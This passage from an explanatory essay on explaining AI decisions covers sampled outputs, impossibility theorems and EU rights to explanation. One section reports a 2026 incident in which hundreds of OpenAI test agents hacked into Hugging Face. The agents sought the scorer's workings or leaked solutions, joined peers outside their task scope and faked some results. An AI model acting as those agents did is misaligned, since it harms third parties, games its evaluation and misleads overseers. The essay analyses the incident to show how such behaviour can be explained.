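Researchers can explain the two probabilities. Suppose that when they delete a missed payment from the application, the probability of "approve" rises to 90%. The missed payment then largely explains why "refuse" had a 49% chance rather than a 10% chance. They could also examine the network to learn how the missed payment affected the scores, or the training data to learn why it affects them at all.

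The applicant, the network and its training cannot, however, explain why the output was "refuse" rather than "approve", because all three would have been the same if it had been "approve". Only the random draw can explain the difference. An investigator who had the seed could explain why the draw was 0.73, but that explanation would have nothing to do with lending.

The missed payment can still matter to this refusal, because the output depends on both the missed payment and the draw. Without the missed payment, any draw below 0.90 would have led to approval, including the actual draw of 0.73. If the draw had been 0.95, the output would have been "refuse" with or without the missed payment.

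If nobody recorded the draw, the investigator knows only that it was at least 0.51, because the output was "refuse". The missed payment made the difference if the draw was below 0.90, and the probability of that is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.80$$

That is a fairly informative thing to be able to tell someone about an output that was nearly a coin toss.

Now suppose the model gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%. If it outputs the likely word, Hempel, Salmon and Railton can all accept the same explanation. About 99 draws in 100 would have produced that word, so whatever explains the 99% probability comes very close to explaining the output.

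If the unlikely word comes out, Hempel's rule leaves it unexplained, while Salmon and Railton would consider it as well explained as the likely one. But the answer to "why this word and not the other?" is now almost entirely the random draw. The applicant probably won't be satisfied to hear that the word had a 1% chance. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) cites Miller's finding that people get less out of explanations based on statistical likelihood than out of those based on causes. The developer can more usefully explain why the probability was 1% and not zero.

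A very unlikely output is also a reason to doubt the explanation, so an investigator should check the lender's log before attributing the output to chance. Suppose that the log shows the wrong application in one case in a hundred, and that the model refuses in 90% of those cases. If the model had a 1% chance of refusing the logged application, a refusal raises the probability that the log is wrong from 1% to about 48%. If it had a 49% chance, a refusal raises that probability only to about 2%.

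Any particular long reply is extremely improbable, so Hempel's rule, taken literally, would leave every long reply unexplained. But people usually want to know why a chatbot gave certain advice, such as to sell their house, rather than why it used those exact words. The probability of that advice, added up over all the ways of wording it, may be very high.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

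In the loan example, the facts that explain the output are given, but in real cases investigators have to find them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that uses software tools and takes many steps on its own. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

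In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a somewhat different account. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

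METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. The agents had found another way to produce the expected answers, but they wrote that the scorer would probably read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. Beliefs and aims can explain an action even when the belief is false, and here they make the attack much easier to understand. An agent that already had the answer and had concluded that its task was impossible had much more use for information about the scorer than for a solution.

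The numbers behind this conclusion come from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts and labelled each agent's reasons for joining, with as many labels as it thought applied. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, in shared infrastructure or login details in 66, and in helping other agents in 21. When it had to pick one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other attempts for about 30.

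The two accounts are therefore more similar than they first appear. METR adds that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent that read a record of another attempt might have wanted to copy the solution or to learn how the scorer had treated it.

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, repeats the ranking in a short summary with the same title but omits the warning. The investigators had to use some AI, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. But they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. The agents had also faked some of the recorded results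 in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious.

A chain of thought can also omit what caused the output. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". Perhaps many agents joined mainly because the others had, and then wrote reasons for what they were already going to do. One OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other. The terms of the inquiry excluded this question.

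They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry would include checking whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. That could take weeks or months. So far, the tentative explanation of why agents with these habits attacked Hugging Face does not cover why the agents had the habits.

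### Stories that fit too well

The explanations about the scorer and about following the crowd both fit the records, which is the main drawback of explaining things only afterwards. J. D. Trout, whom Douglas cites, argues that hindsight and overconfidence are enough to produce a feeling of understanding. Once people know how something turned out, they settle on an account they would never have thought of beforehand.

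Bayes' theorem shows how little such a fit is worth. Let $H_1$ be the story about the scorer, $H_2$ the story about the crowd, and $E$ the records:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If the records are equally probable under both stories, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the records are no reason to prefer either story. Anyone who has seen the records can usually make the probabilities equal by adding a detail to the story that fits less well.

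The formula doesn't depend on whether the story or the evidence came first. Douglas follows Peter Lipton in thinking that the order matters in practice because a successful prediction reassures people that nobody fudged the story to fit the evidence.

Hempel and Oppenheim's article originally included a paragraph saying that scientific explanation owes its importance to its "potential predictive force". Hempel cut it when he reprinted the article in 1965. Douglas wants to recover that idea without the symmetry thesis. In Douglas's view, an explanation needn't have been able to predict the event it explains, but it has to help people make other predictions that can turn out wrong, which just-so stories don't do. Schirris and colleagues go further and make prediction part of their definition, so a description of what a model does counts as an explanation only if it predicts the model's outputs.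 They complain that researchers in medical imaging rarely test their explanations.

Researchers could turn both stories about the agents into predictions. They could put ten agents, one at a time, into a sealed simulation in which a crowd of scripted agents is attacking a site that plainly contains nothing about the scorer. Before running it, they would have to write down how likely each agent is to join in under each story, say 20% under the story about the scorer and 80% under the story about the crowd. If two of the ten then joined, that result would be $4^6$, or 4,096, times as probable under the story about the scorer as under the story about the crowd.

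### Testing an explanation after the event

Predicting outputs for new inputs is usually the easiest way to test an explanation, but it works badly when rival explanations predict nearly the same things. In the cancer study by Schirris and colleagues, the crude rule and the detailed explanation scored almost the same (0.67 and 0.68) even on the 81 pieces of tissue that were further from the borderline. Rival explanations can go on making similar predictions for a very long time. Sarkar mentions the theory of epicycles, which let astronomers predict the positions of the planets very accurately for centuries although it put the Earth at the centre.

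Outputs that depend on chance also take many runs to test. Someone who can't see a model's probabilities directly needs about 10,000 runs to tell a 51% chance of an output from a 50% chance, if the difference must be twice the standard error.

Schirris and colleagues suggest an exercise that would make fudging harder. An investigator would explain a model from scratch without knowing its task, then check the explanation on data from elsewhere. Someone who doesn't know that a network detects dangerous tumours can't use her knowledge of tumours to fill gaps in her explanation.

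Intervening is a stronger test because it can separate two causes that normally occur together. The lender's investigator can delete the missed payment, keep the draw at 0.73 and see what the model outputs, but she needs access to the model. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents were copies of a research prototype, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and withdrew from research access. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR couldn't question the model. Researchers could run the simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, though the two models may have joined for different reasons.

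Even with the original model, nobody could replay the attack with only one thing changed. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, so altering one early message would alter the replies, then the replies to those, and soon the whole history would differ for reasons unconnected with the change. Investigators could rerun the events many times with and without the message and count the attacks. They would learn whether the message makes such attacks more likely, but not whether it was necessary for the one in July.

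Interventions can also miss a cause when a second cause would produce the same result by itself, as when either of the loan applicant's two flags was enough for a refusal. Of the 100 agents, 97 had one of the two most common labels and 89 had the other, so at least 86 had both. If each reason was enough by itself, removing only the interest in the scorer would have changed almost nothing.

An explanation that appeals to training calls for retraining. If rewards for collaboration made the agents join, models trained without those rewards should join less often. One retrained model wouldn't settle it, because the seed alone can change a tendency a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of agents that join varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the rewards really do raise the share by 20 points. If researchers train $n$ models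 with the rewards and $n$ without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$20\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

percentage points. They would need eight models of each kind before the expected difference was twice the standard error. A company is unlikely to pay for sixteen training runs of one of its largest models to check a single explanation. Researchers can afford that many runs with small models, but a small model may not be good enough at hacking to get into a situation where it could join an attack.

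## Arguments that a complete explanation is impossible

Most of the explanations so far have covered a single output or habit of a system. A complete explanation would let someone reconstruct everything the system does. Several writers argue that people can never have such an explanation of a capable AI system, however good research methods become. Most of their arguments depend on compressibility, which is how much a description can be shortened without losing information.

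### From tic-tac-toe to Go

Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. For a program that follows them, those rules are a complete explanation that a child could learn.

Nobody knows a short list of rules that does the same for Go, and no Go manual has made its readers unbeatable, though people have written them for centuries. Counting only reasonable moves, Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about $10^{1600}$ games. A rule that excluded half of them would hardly help, since it would take more than 5,000 such rules to single out one game. They also think that a player who has learned any short list of rules still has a lot to gain from the remaining ones.

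A huge number of games doesn't by itself make a short list impossible. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With big enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, yet a simple calculation on the sizes of the heaps always finds a winning move if there is one. So Go may have a short list that nobody has discovered.

Lillicrap and Kording's other evidence comes from attempts to shrink networks. As of 2019, engineers couldn't readily reduce a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the reduced networks either. This is one reason they prefer to study how networks learn. But the limits of the methods engineers had tried don't prove that no shorter description exists.

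### Simplified or exact

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an advanced system could explain some of its decisions only by simplifying the explanation, which would make it less accurate, or by reporting every factor exactly, which would just give people a copy of the network.

In Yampolskiy's example, an AI system uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a mortgage. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and the network's weights is of no use to the applicant. An explanation that names only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed, and the system might have decided differently based on those two alone.

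The short explanation is inaccurate only in some cases. Suppose the system adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. This applicant loses 30 points for missed payments and 20 for her low income, and each of the other 98 facts can add or remove at most 0.3. Those 98 facts could add at most 29.4 points, which would leave her at −20.6. "Your missed payments and your income" is then an exact explanation of the refusal, although it doesn't give her score. If each of the other facts could add a whole point, together they could outweigh those two, and Yampolskiy's objection would apply.

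Yampolskiy supports the dilemma with a fact about data compression. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true at every length, so some strings can't be shortened. This doesn't show that a trained network, which has picked up many regularities, is one of them.

Yampolskiy's second claim is that people wouldn't understand some exact explanations. Programmers could in principle turn any network into a giant tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not follow. A chess program might justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other decisions could have proofs too long for anyone to check. Yampolskiy also predicts that people won't understand ideas that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high.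 This argument is weak because IQ scores compare people with one another and don't measure how hard an idea is.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully explain simple systems, such as a program for tic-tac-toe. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, draws this boundary more precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. If an explanation gives the same output as the model on every input, then any program for the explanation is also a program for the model. The explanation therefore can't have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model, and any simpler explanation must be wrong on at least one input. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't establish how often a simpler explanation is wrong or whether a particular network has a short program.

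### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the system's task. They argue that four things can't all be true at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Their theorem uses three quantities:

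- **Complexity.** $C(y \mid x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the output $y$ when given the input $x$.
- **Perplexity.** If the AI gives the right output a probability of $Q(y \mid x)$, its perplexity is $1/Q(y \mid x)$. The logarithm of this is low when the AI performs well. A probability of 1/8, for example, gives a log perplexity of 3 bits.
- **Length.** A completely faithful explanation $e_x$ is a text from which a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate the probability of every possible output for the input $x$, as precisely as anyone likes. It has $|e_x|$ characters, and each takes up to $L$ bits, which is 7 for plain English text.

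Averaged over the inputs the AI receives and the right outputs for them, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L\,|e_X|\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] - \text{small terms}$$

One of the small terms is $2\log_2(L|e_X| + 1)$, averaged in the same way. The other is a constant that depends on the interpreter but not on the AI.

The proof reconstructs the correct output from the explanation and one additional number. The explanation gives the probability of every possible output, so a program can assign each output a separate interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals its probability. A number inside the correct output's interval identifies that output. Shorter intervals require more digits, and the number takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. A fixed program can print the output from the explanation and this number, so their combined length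 can't be much less than that of the shortest program that prints it.

Suppose the right reply to a prompt is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest program that produces it from the prompt is 900 bits. A model gives this reply a probability of $2^{-200}$, so its log perplexity on the reply is 200 bits. The explanation has to supply the other 700 of the program's 900 bits. The logarithmic term reduces this to about 682 bits, or 98 characters, if we ignore the constant. With a much worse model, which gave the reply a probability of $2^{-850}$, the explanation would have to supply only 50 bits, before subtracting the logarithmic term.

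### How large the minimum can get

Ninety-eight characters is about a line of text, which anyone can read. The minimum length grows with the complexity of the outputs, but an output's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can always contain the output and print it.

A 500-word chatbot reply has about 2,800 characters, including spaces, or 19,600 bits at 7 bits per character. For replies of this length, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than the reply itself, which takes about two minutes to read.

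In Suzuki and Wang's practical example, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, come to 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at an average speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take 14 years to read. This shows that one particular explanation, the full list of weights, is unreadable. For 500-word replies, the minimum that the theorem sets for every explanation is nearly three million times smaller than that list.

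The minimum can be higher for images. An uncompressed picture of a million pixels takes about 24 million bits, which would take roughly two days to read without stopping. Suzuki and Wang also note that the theorem still applies if the numbers inside the network count as part of its output. The minimum could then be enormous, because a large network computes so many numbers for each word. But few people who ask why a chatbot gave certain advice want an explanation that reproduces all those numbers.

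The minimum is often much lower than the length of the output. If a question has many good answers, even a perfect model has to spread its probability over them, so its log perplexity is high. When the outputs are complex only because of this variety, log perplexity can account for all their complexity, and the theorem then sets no minimum for the explanation. The minimum is high when a question has one right answer, that answer is complicated, and the model gives it high probability. For example, if a model has memorised a random password of 10,000 digits, a completely faithful explanation of what it returns when asked for the password has to contain the password, which takes about 33,000 bits.

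### A telephone directory

Suzuki and Wang's theorem applies to one input at a time. They extend it to a system's whole behaviour by observing that an explanation of all of it must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input, which gives a surprisingly low minimum length.

Suppose an automated enquiry service knows the telephone numbers of a million people, each with seven random digits. Each number takes about 23 bits, so the observation implies only that an explanation of the whole service needs at least about 23 bits, although it needs far more. The proof still works if we treat a million questions as one input and their answers as one output, which raises the minimum to about 23 million bits, or two days of non-stop reading.

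Suzuki and Wang's conclusion about whole behaviour is probably right, even though their theorem doesn't quite establish it. A large language model has learned an enormous number of arbitrary facts, and an explanation that reproduced all its answers would have to include them.

But everyone can understand the telephone service. It looks up the name in a list and reads out the number. This explanation leaves nothing mysterious about how the service works, though it isn't completely faithful, because nobody could work out the numbers from it. If someone asks why the service gave a certain number for Jane Smith, "that is the number next to her name" is a short and correct answer.

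A chatbot is unlikely to be this simple. The service has one mechanism and a lot of data, while a chatbot may have thousands of mechanisms that affect one another. If those mechanisms are as irregular as the telephone numbers, no short summary will describe how the chatbot works. Nobody knows how much of a large network is like the list and how much is like the procedure for using it, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't separate the two because it measures only their total length.

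### Short and clear are different things

Suzuki and Wang use length because they can measure it, whereas nobody agrees on how to define "interpretable". They claim only that an interpretable explanation has to be short. They also address long texts with simple patterns, which seem to be exceptions. Anyone can understand "01" repeated a million times, but its complexity is low because a one-line program can print it.

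A short, complete description of a system may not explain its outputs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a superhuman player that learned its games using only the rules and a training algorithm. Both are simple to describe, and anyone with enough computing power, the same software and the same random choices could use them to rebuild the whole network, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But someone who read the rules and the algorithm wouldn't learn why AlphaZero made a particular move.

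(This route doesn't make a language model's description short, because the recipe for training it would have to include the training text, which usually takes up more space than the weights.)

Finzi and colleagues think that Kolmogorov complexity misses what matters here because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They also discuss the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine which squares of a grid switch on or off at each step. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, but someone with less time does better to learn about the objects that appear, such as the glider, a pattern of five squares that moves diagonally across the grid. Because the rules already imply everything about gliders, describing them makes the explanation longer and tells the unlimited observer nothing new, but it makes the explanation much more useful to a person.

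Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they set no limit on computing time. This matters a lot if the explanation is for people, because it would count as completely faithful even if their interpreter took a trillion years to get from the text to the probabilities.

### What the reader already knows

Hill's argument relied on the background knowledge that people share, which also lets them keep their explanations short. In Suzuki and Wang's theorem, the listener's knowledge is part of the interpreter, so it affects the constant, which is one of the small terms.

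The constant doesn't depend on the AI, but it may be large. In their proof, it includes three times the length of the interpreter program. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that a person stores about 1.5 megabytes of information about their own language, or 12 million bits. An interpreter with that knowledge would make the constant at least 36 million bits. The theorem would then set no minimum for explanations of a 500-word reply, whose complexity is at most about 19,600 bits. Even if a tighter proof counted the interpreter only once, the reply would need to be about 300,000 words long before the minimum rose above zero.

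In the extreme case where the interpreter already contains a copy of the AI, "it's that one" is a completely faithful explanation. That would be cheating, but it shows that how long an explanation must be depends on who it is for. Rao mentions work by Jung and Nardelli that accounts for this by measuring how much a user learns about the AI's predictions from an explanation, given what the user already knows.

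This doesn't prove that short explanations exist. The reader's knowledge helps only if it is relevant, and knowing English may not help much in understanding what a network has learned about pixels.

### When the inputs change

Someone who accepts a simplified explanation may hope that its errors are rare. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, shows that they can become common when the inputs change. Let $f_W$ be the true model and $f_E$ the predictions someone would make from the explanation. On ordinary inputs $P$, their average losses $\mathcal{L}$ differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon_0$. But there is some group of inputs on which the explanation does worse by at least $\delta$ on average. If inputs from this group replace a share $\lambda$ of the ordinary ones, giving a new mixture $\tilde{P}$, then

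$$\mathcal{L}(f_E, \tilde{P}) - \mathcal{L}(f_W, \tilde{P}) \;\geq\; \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

One example is the classifier that measures how yellow the lower half of a photograph is. The explanation "it labels deserts 'camel' and meadows 'cow'" matched its output on 970 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.03 if each mismatch counts as a loss of 1. If the explanation is wrong for 80% of meadows with dry grass, then guaranteeing an error rate of at least 20% requires the share of dry meadows to be $\lambda = (0.20 + 0.03)/0.8$, or about 29%. At that share, the actual error rate would be about 25%. The formula gives a lower figure because it allows for the worst case.

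Li calls such a shift modest, but replacing more than a quarter of the photographs is quite a big change. Even so, a dry summer could cause one that large without anyone noticing that the explanation had stopped working.

The result holds only if the explanation does badly on some group of inputs. Rao's theorem guarantees that a simpler explanation is wrong on some input, but that input might never occur in practice. An explanation can also be limited to certain inputs. "It labels green meadows 'cow'" covers only green meadows, so adding photographs of dry ones can't make it wrong. Similarly, changing the other photographs can't falsify a claim about a single photograph, such as that replacing its sand with grass would have changed its label.

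Li makes a stronger claim in the title, based partly on an experiment with 10,000 simulated credit scores. A simple formula produced each score from four facts about the applicant, such as recent credit inquiries. Li trained several kinds of model to predict the scores and used Shapley values to measure how much each fact mattered. The models were all accurate, but their Shapley values differed, in some cases enough to change the ranking of the facts. In the true formula, for example, credit use mattered slightly more than missed payments (25 against 24), but in one network it mattered less (22.6 against 25.4).

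Li concludes that the data can't show which explanation is true, which is a problem for someone who wants to know how credit scores work. If the goal is to understand one of the models, though, the differences between the explanations may not be errors, because the models may use the facts differently.

### From whole behaviour to one output

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a given use. Their theorem does not show that nobody can explain an AI's outputs.

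A completely faithful explanation can fail to explain an output. For the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from" and the invented vocabulary of three words, a list of the words' exact probabilities is a completely faithful explanation of what the network does with that sentence, by Suzuki and Wang's definition. The list is also short, but it doesn't show whether the network chose "barking" because of the word "dog". "With 'baby' instead of 'dog', 'crying' would have been more likely" might answer that question, even though it is so incomplete that nobody could calculate the three probabilities from it.

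Rao proves that an explanation which has to be accurate only near certain inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model. The saving can be huge. Suppose someone describes a smooth function by dividing the range of each input into ten steps and listing one value for each combination. Two inputs need 100 values, but 20 inputs need $10^{20}$. An explanation of one applicant's refusal has to cover only the combinations close to hers. (Shapley values also concern a single case, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that they can still mislead, so being local isn't enough to make an explanation good.)

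Researchers who find one computation behind a behaviour can't easily tell whether it is the only one, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability. The review adds that most current methods for finding circuits explain only one token at a time, so behaviour that develops over a long reply remains hard to summarise. These are practical difficulties, and none of the theorems implies that they are permanent.

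*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes the most pessimistic position, that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones nobody can explain. It still recommends looking for local causal explanations and reducing the most dangerous blind spots. It considers the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on features and circuits valuable, though local and approximate.

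Li also gives some evidence that imperfect explanations help. GPT-4o predicted the simulated credit scores with a typical error of 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with an explanation that had 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true one. The explanations described how the scores depend on the four facts, so the experiment tests whether they help with prediction, not whether they help anyone understand a network.

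The theorems affect what a regulator can reasonably demand. Rao proves that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. If the House of Lords committee's "full and satisfactory explanation" meant a complete one, probably nobody could provide it for a large network. The theorems don't rule out a full answer to why a particular person didn't get a loan, if that is what the committee meant.

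### Unexplainable and unpredictable

Yampolskiy notes that unexplainability isn't the same as unpredictability, and Suzuki and Wang's inequality shows how they differ. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The best model gives every sequence a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so the log perplexity is 1,000 bits. A typical sequence also has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the explanation needs to supply almost no information. The explanation "each toss is heads or tails with equal probability" is completely faithful, although nobody can predict the sequence without the program's seed.

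The telephone service, by contrast, always gives the same number for the same name, so a model with the directory has a log perplexity of zero. Anyone with a copy of the service can predict every answer, but a complete explanation still takes 23 million bits.

Randomness and the length of a complete explanation also have different remedies. Revealing the random seed makes a chatbot's next word predictable without shortening a complete explanation of the network that computed the probabilities. A partial explanation can be short, but it won't help anyone guess a random draw.

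Finzi and colleagues propose separate measures for unpredictability and learnable structure. Time-bounded entropy measures how much of some data remains unpredictable to an observer with limited computing power. Their new measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure such an observer can learn from the data. The output of a good random-number program has high entropy and almost no epiplexity for anyone without the seed. A chaotic system, such as the logistic map, can be high in both.

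The two limits can also occur together. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to go through all its steps. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, he argues that forcing machine learning to be understandable would prevent it from using such processes. If a network does use one, nobody can predict the result by a shortcut or explain it with a shorter procedure that always gives the same answer. People could still run a copy of the network with one input changed and see how the result differs.

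## What explanations can be used for when behaviour is unpredictable

An explanation can be useful without being complete, and how much it must include depends on its use. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) ask why a car is red. "Because someone painted it red" and "because the dealer had no other colour" may both be true, but only the second helps someone who wonders why a friend who dislikes red bought the car. They argue that a practical explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, let the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least roughly true. A bank that tells an applicant "the algorithm said no" gives a true reason, but they compare this to telling a child "because I said so".

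People usually want explanations of AI systems so they can repair a fault, contest a decision, judge whether a system is safe to release, or decide who is responsible for some harm.

### Repairing a fault

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to explain a tendency, because a fault that won't recur doesn't need fixing. She also needs a cause she can change. The explanation that the camels in the training photographs stood in deserts is close to ideal, because she can collect photographs of camels on grass. Someone with no access to the training can sometimes change how they use the model. For example, a programmer who knows that Gemma 3 27B relies on the names of a function's inputs can rename them before asking about the function.

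Fixing a problem doesn't always require explaining it. OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins by telling it in a prompt to stop. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone showed how it works.

Sampling makes a repair harder to confirm. Suppose a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1% of its replies to some prompt, and after the repair the developer runs the prompt 100 times and sees no dangerous advice. Even if the repair did nothing, she had a 37% chance of that result. With 300 clean runs, the chance falls to about 5%. For most models, 300 runs cost little money.

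Retraining is a bigger problem. Changing only the random seed can change a model's tendencies, as it did with the hundred copies of BERT, so a developer who retrains a model to remove one fault may introduce another. Her explanation of the old fault gives her reason to expect that retraining will remove it, but she still has to test the new model for other faults.

### A refused phone contract

Someone who contests a decision needs an explanation of a single output. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that output was an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk.

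The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the company provided none. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice exactly what the company had to tell her. The enforcing court's own expert thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the answer.

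The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data, because people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. Its main requirements are these:

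- The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used.
- It must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the real profile gave a different result from the one that Dun & Bradstreet reported, the company has to explain the difference.
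- A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The theorems about complete explanations therefore don't undermine this right. The Court rejected the formula by itself, although it was the most faithful explanation available, because CK couldn't have used it.

### Testing a contrastive answer

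The judgment also says that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much a change in CK's data would have altered the result. This is a contrastive explanation, such as "If you hadn't missed a payment, we would have accepted you." It is short, and it gives the customer a way to contest the decision, since she may be able to prove that she paid.

A contrast on its own probably doesn't meet the Court's requirements, because it doesn't show which other data the system used. The company can also choose which contrast to give. Suppose an applicant is 5 points below the threshold, having lost 10 points for her neighbourhood and 8 for a short time in her job. "With a longer time in your job, you would have passed" and "In another neighbourhood, you would have passed" are both true, but she learns only from the second that the company marked her down for where she lives, which she may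 consider unfair. She needs a list of the data and a contrast for each important item. Where two facts are each enough for a refusal, like the flags at the first lender, she also needs to know what would have happened if neither had applied.

The contrast has to come from the system that made the decision. An explanation of an equal weighting that nobody used would be useless to CK, however clearly the company wrote it.

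Random draws add a complication that was absent from CK's case. For the applicant whom a language model had a 49% probability of refusing, and did refuse, the lender can give an exact contrast only if it recorded the draw.

But that applicant would probably care more that an identical application had a 51% chance of success. That may be her best ground for contesting the refusal, and a contrast about her data alone would leave it out. The "procedure actually applied" presumably includes the draw, so the lender should have to mention it.

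### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces, also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in an annex to the Act. These include credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. A person qualifies for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements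 of the decision.

A contrast about the network explains only part of a decision that a person makes using its output. Suppose a bank clerk reads the network's score and refuses a loan. "Without the missed payment, your score would have been above the threshold" explains the score. To explain the system's role, the bank must also say whether the clerk would have refused an applicant with a good score. If the clerk follows the score in nearly every case, the two contrasts together are a decent explanation. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

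Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Sozialministerium gave consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July without changing Article 86, but it postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also describes this postponement. Article 86 therefore depends on a category whose rules do not yet apply, and it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it before December 2027.

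Under the amended Act, the rules apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could apparently keep using an old system unchanged and never have to explain a credit refusal under Article 86, though the GDPR right might still apply.

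### Who is owed an explanation?

Both of these rights belong to the person affected. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern through computational systems owe explanations primarily to the whole political community:

1. Governments and companies increasingly use these systems to govern, which means to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works.
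2. Power of this kind is acceptable only if its holders follow proper limits and procedures and have a right to the power, which Lazar thinks must come from democratic authorisation. Good results aren't enough.
3. Neither condition is fully met unless reasonably competent citizens can find out whether it is met.
4. Citizens can find this out only if the powerful can explain how they decide.
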